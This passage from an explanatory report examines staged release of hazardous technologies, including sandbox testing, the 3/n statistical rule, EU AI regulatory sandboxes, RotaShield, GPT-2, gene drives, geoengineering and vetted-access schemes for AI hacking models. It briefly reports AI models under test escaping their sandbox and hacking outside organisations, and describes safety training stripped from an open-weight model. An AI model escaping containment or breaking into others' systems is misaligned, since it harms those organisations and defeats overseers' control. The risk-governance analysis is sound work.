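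Containment can fail too. In 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS in an outbreak that infected nine people, one of whom died. Investigators pointed to virus that staff had moved from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one after a treatment that did not fully inactivate it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has since said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*.

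A sandbox needs someone watching it who can stop a test quickly. OpenAI now recommends separate controls for preventing, detecting and limiting a breach, each of which should work even if the others fail. Asilomar's organisers combined secure rooms with weakened bacteria for similar reasons.

### What an exit criterion should contain

An exit criterion states what result lets a capability leave the sandbox. A good one covers at least the following:

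1. **The passing result.** Reviewers should write it down before the test, since people who have spent months on a product will be tempted to explain away a bad score.
2. **The effort behind the test.** It should specify the testers' skill, time and tools, because almost any capability looks safe if nobody tries hard to misuse it.
3. **The match with the next stage.** A test of a model without internet access says little about a product that will have it.
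4. **A containment check.** Somebody should explain every irregularity in the logs and verify that whatever leaves is what people believe it to be. The Beijing institute needed this check.
5. **The scope of the pass.** It should name the stage that the result permits and the changes that would cancel it.

For example, a test of an AI model might give five experienced security testers two weeks each to produce a working attack on any of 20 current programs, using the model with its safeguards turned off (these numbers are invented). If none of them succeeded, the developer could offer hosted access to 1,000 users. This permission would lapse if the developer retrained the model or connected it to new tools.

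Even a well-designed test leaves some risk that the testers never saw. Suppose a capability causes harm in a fraction *p* of uses. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a useful approximation:

highest failure rate still plausible ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. If people used the capability a million times, that would mean 10,000 harmful outcomes. To bring the plausible rate down to 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean trials.

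The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Attackers look for requests that work and then repeat them, so a failure that appeared in no trial could become common within days of release. A clean result supports a release only at a scale and to users similar to those in the tests.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A "regulatory sandbox" is in practice closer to a limited deployment than to an isolated test, because real customers use the product. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, defines it as a supervised space where companies can test an innovation in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. The regulator may suspend some of the usual rules.

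Regulatory sandboxes began with British financial technology in 2016. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, reports that studies associate them with less legal uncertainty and more venture investment. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that firms that entered the British scheme raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%. The regulator chose which firms entered, so some of the gap may reflect better firms, though the researchers tried to allow for this. These figures also measure what the firms gained, whereas a hazard reviewer would want to know how many customers the trials harmed and how many bad products they stopped.

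The European Union is now applying the idea to AI. Article 57 in *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but an amendment adopted in 2026 moved it to August 2, 2027, according to the latest update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and in August of that year it was the only one running in the EU.

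A company that enters a sandbox agrees on a plan with the national authority, covering the objectives, conditions, methods and timeframe. The authority supervises the work and can suspend or end it if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. The company stays liable for damage to third parties, but it faces no fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

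At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can use the report as evidence when it seeks approval for its product, but the report does not itself grant approval. Digital Policy Alert reports that, under draft rules the European Commission put out for consultation in December 2025, an exit report would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity. The report is made public only if the company and the authority both agree.

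Marcelin warns that developers may choose whichever country has the least demanding sandbox. On December 4, 2026, the Council of the EU announced common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, including procedures for ending experiments that could do harm (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles are recommendations and may do little to even out standards.

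Companies join AI regulatory sandboxes voluntarily, so a developer with a hazardous model can stay out. It is less clear how far the AI Act applies to a developer's private tests. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases have raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

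## Limited deployment on a small scale

A limited deployment keeps the harm from a capability small while the institution learns what ordinary use is like. How much the institution learns depends on how it limits the deployment and what kind of harm it is looking for.

### What an institution can cap

The most common cap is on the number of users. If each user has the same small chance of causing harm, a service with 1,000 users will cause about a thousandth of the harm of a service with a million, and its owner can still see what people do with it. The owner usually has to cap each account's use as well, because one account can run a script that sends a million requests. Harms that require many users, such as a flood of fake reviews, will not show up in a release this small.

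Limiting the area of a trial suits technologies that spread physically, such as modified crops. Places outside the trial stay safe, and researchers can compare them with the trial area to separate the effect of the crop from that of the weather. The site should be isolated enough to contain the crop but similar enough to other places for the results to apply there. Such sites are hard to find because the features that make a place easy to isolate, such as the water around an island, often also make it unlike other places.

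A time limit on a trial forces someone to review the results before people come to depend on the technology. However, the trial cannot reveal harms that appear only after it ends.

Developers can also limit a technology's functions, as OpenAI did when it kept Astra's full hacking abilities from ordinary users. This does the most to prevent severe harm, but the developer learns nothing about the functions it left out. Releasing a smaller AI model first is a milder version of this. The small model provides some evidence about the large one, as long as the two differ only in degree.

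### How much a clean trial proves

The 3/*n* rule for sandbox tests also applies to real use. After *n* independent uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 such uses, an institution can rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,300.

The same arithmetic helps to set the next cap. If all uses so far have been harmless and the next stage has *k* times as many, it could plausibly cause up to 3*k* harmful outcomes, whatever *n* was. Going from 10,000 harmless uses to another 100,000 means accepting that up to 30 of the new uses might do harm. An institution that would accept only six should cap the next stage at 20,000. Smaller stages make deployment slower. Getting from 1,000 total uses to a million takes seven stages if each is twice the total so far, but only three if each is ten times the total.

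These figures are too optimistic if the uses are not independent. A hundred people who each use a product 100 times provide fewer than 10,000 independent tests, because someone who used it safely yesterday will probably use it safely today. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the total number of uses, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of uses per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's uses are, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 10,000 uses are equivalent to about 920 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 300.

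### The RotaShield vaccine

In August 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In trials before then, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another, compared with one of about 4,600 infants who received a placebo. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

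RotaShield's label mentioned intussusception as a possible side effect, and doctors watched for it. By July 1999 they had given about 1.5 million doses, and the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Later studies estimated the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

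At that rate, the trials were too small to settle the question, since they would have produced about one extra case. Even with no cases, the 3/*n* rule would have excluded only rates above 1 in 3,300, three times the true risk.

A capped launch could have shown whether the vaccine caused the condition. If doctors had first given the vaccine to 100,000 infants and followed all of them, about ten extra cases would have appeared, most within two weeks of the first dose. Only about two infants in a group that size would normally develop the condition in any two weeks, so the excess would have been obvious.

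The makers of the next two vaccines ran much larger trials instead. The RotaTeq trial enrolled about 70,000 infants and the Rotarix trial about 63,000, and roughly half of each group received a placebo. More than 30,000 infants therefore received each vaccine, which is about what the 3/*n* rule requires to exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000. Neither trial found an increased risk. After millions of infants had been vaccinated, researchers did find an increase of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000, but health authorities judged that the benefits were far greater.

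During the wait for a safer vaccine, rotavirus was killing around half a million young children a year, mostly in poor countries, where a 1 in 10,000 risk of a usually treatable obstruction might well have been worth taking. RotaTeq did not reach the American market until 2006.

### Deliberate misuse

The 3/*n* rule assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones. This is roughly true of a vaccine, but an attacker who finds a weakness during a closely watched pilot has good reason to wait until the full release to exploit it.

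Early users are also few and unrepresentative, so a pilot can easily miss rare malicious users. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a certain capability to cause a disaster. A pilot with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a general release to 100 million people would include about 100. If the developer vetted the pilot's users and kept out nine in ten would-be attackers, the pilot's chance of including one would fall to about 0.1%. Vetting makes the pilot safer, but it also makes a pilot without incidents weaker evidence that general release would be safe.

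The value of a small deployment also depends on how much harm a single incident can do. Researchers running a vaccine trial can detect a side effect after a few cases and stop. If one use of a capability could start an epidemic, stopping after the first incident would be too late. Capping the number of users makes such an incident less likely but doesn't reduce its severity.

Caps work better against misuse that requires volume. A fraudster who can send only 50 messages a day may not find the work worthwhile. A pilot can also test the developer's defences, for example by having hired testers attack the product without warning the staff who monitor it. The developer knows how many attacks the testers made, so it can calculate what share the staff caught. It can't calculate this for real attacks, because it doesn't know how many went undetected.

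### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried to learn about misuse from a limited release when it published its language model GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and abuse, so it released smaller versions first. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not take any of them back.

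Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* sorts potential abusers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups such as state-backed propagandists. The last group worried OpenAI most and was the hardest to observe, since skilled operators don't discuss their plans on public forums.

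Four universities and research institutes studied GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI saw some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but found no misuse. In August, OpenAI had said that misuse of the 774-million version might change its plans, but not how much misuse it would take.

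Meanwhile, outsiders were building their own versions. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews to trace how they did it. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest model and planned to publish it. OpenAI staff failed to dissuade him, but he changed his mind after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the model itself mattered less than setting a norm of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original.

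In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a replica of the full model. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though one of them thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. Google wanted researchers to use its chips, so it had a commercial reason to help. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model of its own.

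Other companies cooperated. Hugging Face held back its larger version until OpenAI had released one, and NVIDIA published the code for a much bigger model but not its parameters. Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" because a malicious person could not have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2 for about four to seven months. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the last version.

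Shevlane also thinks that OpenAI gave outside researchers too little access. The team behind Grover, a similar model that writes fake news, built it after finding OpenAI's terms too restrictive for their research. The Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it either. Wider access might have removed a motive for copying the model, though each extra recipient could also have leaked it.

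Nobody can tell how much harm the delay prevented. OpenAI found no misuse of the smaller versions, but it could not see the most capable attackers, who might have been waiting for a better model. The episode does show that a developer could hold back a model of this kind for months, but probably not for years.

### Modified organisms and gene drives

A genetically modified organism can spread on its own, so regulators try to learn as much as they can before the first open release. The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC follows a step-by-step principle and requires separate consents for field trials and for sale. To run a field trial, a developer sends the national authority a risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The authority normally has 90 days to reply, and the trial cannot start without its written consent. Afterwards, the developer reports what the trial showed about risks to health and the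 environment. If an authority has enough experience with a type of organism, it can propose a simpler procedure for later trials. Consent to sell the organism lasts at most ten years before renewal.

Small-scale deployment suits maize, which mostly stays where farmers plant it. It is harder to apply to a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. Releasing only a few hundred animals may not confine the gene drive to a small area for long.

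In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies recommended five phases: preparation, laboratory research, field research, staged environmental release, and surveillance after release. The committee found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment, but it did support laboratory work and highly controlled field trials. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes has four phases: laboratory work, confined trials, larger open releases to test whether disease falls, and continued monitoring once the mosquitoes are in regular use. If a gene drive spreads easily, a confined trial could become an open release without anyone having decided to make one.

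Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes to use gene drives against malaria, began by releasing sterile modified male mosquitoes that had no gene drive. The release took place in July 2019 in the village of Bana, Burkina Faso. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* reports that the team wanted to estimate how long the males survived, whether they joined mating swarms, how far they flew and how many wild mosquitoes there were. The modified males died sooner and moved less than their unmodified brothers. Since sterile males leave no descendants, the team could learn this without risking a permanent change.

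The next step was a fertile strain, still without a gene drive, whose offspring are almost all male. Target Malaria obtained biosafety and environmental permits in July 2025, along with approval from an ethics committee and the agreement of the villages involved. On August 11 it released about 16,000 males in Souroukoudingan, as Kupferschmidt (2025) reported in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*.

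A week later the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on August 22 the government ended the project. The ministry said it had sealed the facilities that held modified mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News. Politics seems to have influenced the decision more than anything the team measured. A local coalition had campaigned against the release, and AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) described Target Malaria as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers.

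Despite its permits and village consent, the project was halted before it could collect most of the evidence it had hoped for. But because the insects had no gene drive, the modification should fade from the wild population without further releases. If they had carried a drive that spread easily, sealing the laboratory might not have stopped the modification from spreading in the wild.

### Solar geoengineering

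Some scientists want to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and several have published plans to test the idea. A small release would have almost no effect on the climate, which makes it safe but also limits what scientists could learn from it.

In *We can safely experiment with reflecting sunlight away from Earth*, Gruener and Visioni model their plan on clinical trials. In *From Particles to Policy* (2026), Yahav, Spector and colleagues give more weight to cooperation between governments. Most of them work for Stardust Labs, a company that develops particles to reflect sunlight and so has a commercial interest in the tests.

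| Phase | Gruener and Visioni | Yahav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, to study how particles form | Tiny amounts, to test particles and instruments |
| 2 | 10 to 100 times more, to study how particles mix and spread | Two or three countries release tagged particles and try to identify each other's |
| 3 | Cooling of about 0.1°C over five years, if governments agree | More countries and larger amounts, still with no detectable effect on climate, to practise settling disputes |
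| 4 | None | Government-led tests that may affect the climate |

Both plans contain a large jump in scale. Gruener and Visioni estimate that offsetting 1°C of warming would take about 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. At that rate, offsetting 0.1°C would take about 1.2 million tonnes a year, over a thousand times more than the largest release in their second phase. In *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, Nemet (2026) surveyed proposals and found an even wider gap, with early deployment using about ten million times as much material as the largest proposed experiments.

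Intermediate tests would help to fill this gap, but they could not show what global use would do. The eruption of Mount Ruang in 2024 released about 300,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide with no measurable effect on the global climate, so a test with 1,000 tonnes would show how particles behave but not how global use would affect rainfall in India. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, also from Stardust, accept that small experiments cannot determine the effects of global use. Even during a real deployment, natural swings in regional climate could hide those effects for years or decades. There is also only one Earth, so researchers would have no untreated planet for comparison.

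Waxman and colleagues would instead measure how much sunlight the particles reflect and adjust the amount month by month. This would help operators control the cooling, but they would still have to rely on climate models to predict who would get less rain.

Marine cloud brightening, which sprays sea salt to make low clouds more reflective, can be tested more locally. Doherty and colleagues propose starting with areas of about 10 to 100 square kilometres, then moving to regional trials of 1,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)*. Researchers can compare treated clouds with untreated ones nearby, but they would still struggle to connect a brighter patch of cloud to changes in the wider climate.

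Duration matters as much as scale. According to Yahav and colleagues, if a large programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within one to three years. Stopping at 0.1°C of cooling would cause only a small rebound, so a trial needs to end, or at least be seriously considered for ending, before the cooling grows much larger.

Gruener and Visioni reject the idea that outdoor research is a slippery slope. Nemet thinks tests might make deployment more likely whatever the results, and wants programmes to specify in advance what would end them. Yahav and colleagues say a failure in any phase should halt progress until someone fixes the problem. This is a weaker safeguard than Nemet's because it assumes the problem can be fixed and the programme will then continue.

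## Sharing only with vetted recipients

Conditional sharing limits who may use a capability, what they may do with it, and whom they may pass it to. These limits matter when one malicious user could cause a disaster, because capping the number of users does little to contain that risk. Conditional sharing makes most sense when a few recipients can do most of the good, as when a few hundred companies maintain software that billions of people use.

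### Structured access and the gradient of release

An AI developer can let people use a system without giving them a copy of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which users interact with the system indirectly, typically by sending requests to the developer's computers and getting answers back. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the system and prevent them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the system runs in the cloud than on the user's own hardware.

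Hosting also lets the developer cut off a vetted user who turns out to be a criminal, whereas a model file already sent to that user would keep working. Recipients of the file may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who stripped the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200 of computing.

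*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* places these options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman sees a tension along the whole scale between concentrating power and reducing risk. Vetting is separate from these levels, because a developer can vet both people who download a file and people who use a hosted service. For a hazardous capability, it makes sense to combine vetting with hosting so that the developer can still correct a vetting error.

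### How a vetting scheme works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules of one such scheme in unusual detail. The scheme is for security professionals whose work the company's ordinary safeguards would block. It has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
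| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also show that they already do this kind of work. A small testing firm, for example, must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a client reference or a redacted document from a recent job.

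These checks establish who someone is and what they have done, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. They also make misuse easier to trace to a person, which may deter some people who would pass the checks.

Recipients have to protect their accounts, since anyone who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's access. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Organisations attest to these measures themselves, so Anthropic partly relies on their honesty.

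No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference or physical damage. Anthropic keeps participants' data to check for misuse, except when organisations with an exemption use the models internally.

Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that wants to use the models for clients needs separate approval for each service. Its clients may receive finished work that its staff have reviewed, but they cannot prompt the model or see its raw output. Without this rule, an approved firm could resell access to people Anthropic would have turned away.

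Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but a former user still knows about any flaws and exploits the model has already found.

The tiers differ a great deal in practice. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. At that tier, Anthropic depends almost entirely on choosing the right people and on noticing if it has chosen the wrong ones.

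### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

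Anthropic withheld the model because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses. It also wanted to give defenders a head start, because it expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon (within 6 to 12 months, by its June estimate). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

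Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven named partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency,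 ENISA, also got access. IDM reported that Anthropic would not publish the full list of organisations or countries. Outsiders therefore could not check how well it had applied its criteria.

A week later Anthropic released most of the capability to everyone by launching one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the public, passes requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing members, has the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes caught harmless requests but were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned a programme that would lift the biology safeguards for a small number of researchers. Anthropic had placed conditions on access to the whole model for about two months, and from then on it placed them only on access to the dangerous functions.

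Hosting also made the vetted users dependent on the service staying available. Later in June, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In October the company reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. It based this figure on a survey of some partners and thought the true impact was at least five times higher.

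It is not known how many of these the partners have fixed. Mozilla reported fixing 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, but most partners repair their own products without announcing each flaw. The detailed public figures cover a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software and reports what it finds to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of November 2:

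| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Much of the delay came before Anthropic sent the reports. It had passed on only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings, though others had already reported some of the rest. The company says human review is the slowest step. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them that way.

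Critics of the figures include the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), who complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. However, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, which is some evidence that it is better at hacking in general.

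VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the gap between this count and the figure of 629 to different definitions. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, whereas the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone.

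Even with the higher figure, the maintainers' workload is a problem, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws. An institution that shares a tool for finding flaws also needs to help people repair them, or the number of known but unrepaired flaws may grow.

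VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, because defenders would hear about flaws first and patch them before they became public, so few attackers would get to use them.

The fix rate for open-source software is a poor guide to the Glasswing partners' rate, because a company that scans its own code can assign staff to repair it, while a volunteer has to find the time. Business customers using a public Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. The partners probably had a higher fix rate than the volunteers, but outsiders can't tell how much higher without the partners' figures.

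### Unauthorised access to Mythos

A small group of people in a private online chat reportedly began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the access came through a contractor's environment and that Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

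If the report is right, Anthropic's monitoring missed the group for two weeks. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone copied the model itself, so the company could still cut off the group's access.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak is:

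1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 5,000 people and an invented *p* of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 39%. If 50 organisations had 25 approved users each, there would be 1,250 people and the chance would fall to about 12%. Expanding to 200 organisations under the same cap would bring it back to 39%. A cap on users per organisation therefore leaves room to admit more organisations, but the chance still rises with each one added. Lindner went further and inferred that China must already have breached the model, which is speculation.

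### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI opened its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to a broader group early on. It describes the scheme as a framework based on identity and trust that gives verified defenders fewer refusals while still restricting requests that could cause real harm. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that the company hoped to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most permissive models went to a smaller group under stricter verification and monitoring. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals in that group had to turn on extra account security, while organisations could attest that their logins resisted phishing.

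Anthropic first chose organisations whose software mattered to the most people, while OpenAI took applications from anyone who could show they were a defender. Choosing by importance gives the tool to organisations whose fixes each protect many users. Taking applications finds capable people the developer has never heard of, but it also invites attackers to apply. The schemes have since converged. Anthropic now takes applications too, and OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

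On September 30, 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and release it only to a restricted group (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google restricted the whole model, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview in April, whereas OpenAI had held back only Astra's hacking functions. Restricting the whole model is safer if the developer doubts that its safeguards can separate the dangerous functions from the rest. But it also denies the public every harmless use, from translation to tutoring, and that loss grows quickly with time.

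### The H5N1 influenza papers

AI developers can share a capability conditionally because they own the computers it runs on. Scientific journals have no equivalent control, and an attempt in 2011 and 2012 to share research findings only with people who needed them failed because there was no one to run it.

The research concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

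In December 2011, NSABB, the US biosecurity board, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US government said it would work on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists tracking the virus in the wild. The editor of *Science* said the journal would cooperate only if there was such a plan.

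The plan needed someone to hold the details, decide who qualified and deal with recipients who broke the rules. No organisation had that job, and a recipient in one country would have been hard to punish from another. US export controls exempt openly published research, so sharing a restricted version with foreign recipients might have required licences. A federal agency that held the details might also have had to disclose them under freedom-of-information law.

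In February 2012, a group of mostly influenza specialists convened by the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up a system of controlled distribution quickly enough, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. NSABB reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice. Its members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the details might help countries spot dangerous strains.

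The Dutch government then held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the paper to *Science*, under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. Fouchier objected but applied for the licence, and the government granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

The episode counts as a failure of conditional sharing even if full publication was the right outcome, because the journals and governments never got to choose between them. Once the system for sharing fell through, they could only publish everything or keep the details from the people monitoring the virus. The findings were also no longer fully secret, since Fouchier had presented them at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers had read the manuscripts. An institution that wants the option of conditional sharing has to set up the system before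 it needs it. Microsoft's team had such a system in 2025, when it placed its ricin data with a nonprofit that was ready to vet requests.

### Tiers for biological data and tiers run by regulators

In *Science* in early 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed such a system for the data that train biological AI models. It would have five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open at level 0. The higher levels would cover data from which a model could learn more about what makes a virus dangerous. Users would face stricter conditions at each level, from registering an account to working only inside a secure computing environment.

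The secure environment protects data in some of the ways that hosting protects a model. Researchers bring their software to the data, and the data never leave. But a model trained inside could retain much of the information in the data, so the scheme also needs a rule about who may take out the trained model. The environment can do little to restrict data that people have already published, so it is more useful for data from experiments that nobody has run yet.

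*MAIAM* would apply tiers to AI systems as a whole and take the job of defining them away from developers.

- "AI for Learning" covers systems with deliberately limited abilities, which anyone could download and use anonymously.
- "AI for Exploration" covers research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as systems become more capable.
- "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is for vetted organisations, which would use the systems under logging and could lose access.

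An assessor would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier indicated by any of these scores, so a developer couldn't get a powerful system into the open tier by calling it educational.

The proposal would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the tiers. It compares the international part of this work to that of the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet. But people follow IETF standards voluntarily because otherwise their equipment won't work with everyone else's. A developer that ignored an access tier would lose nothing technically and might gain customers, so the tiers would need legal force. Regulators would also need to see developers' test results and usage records to tell whether a system was in the right tier.

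### Whether vetting is fair to small defenders and other countries

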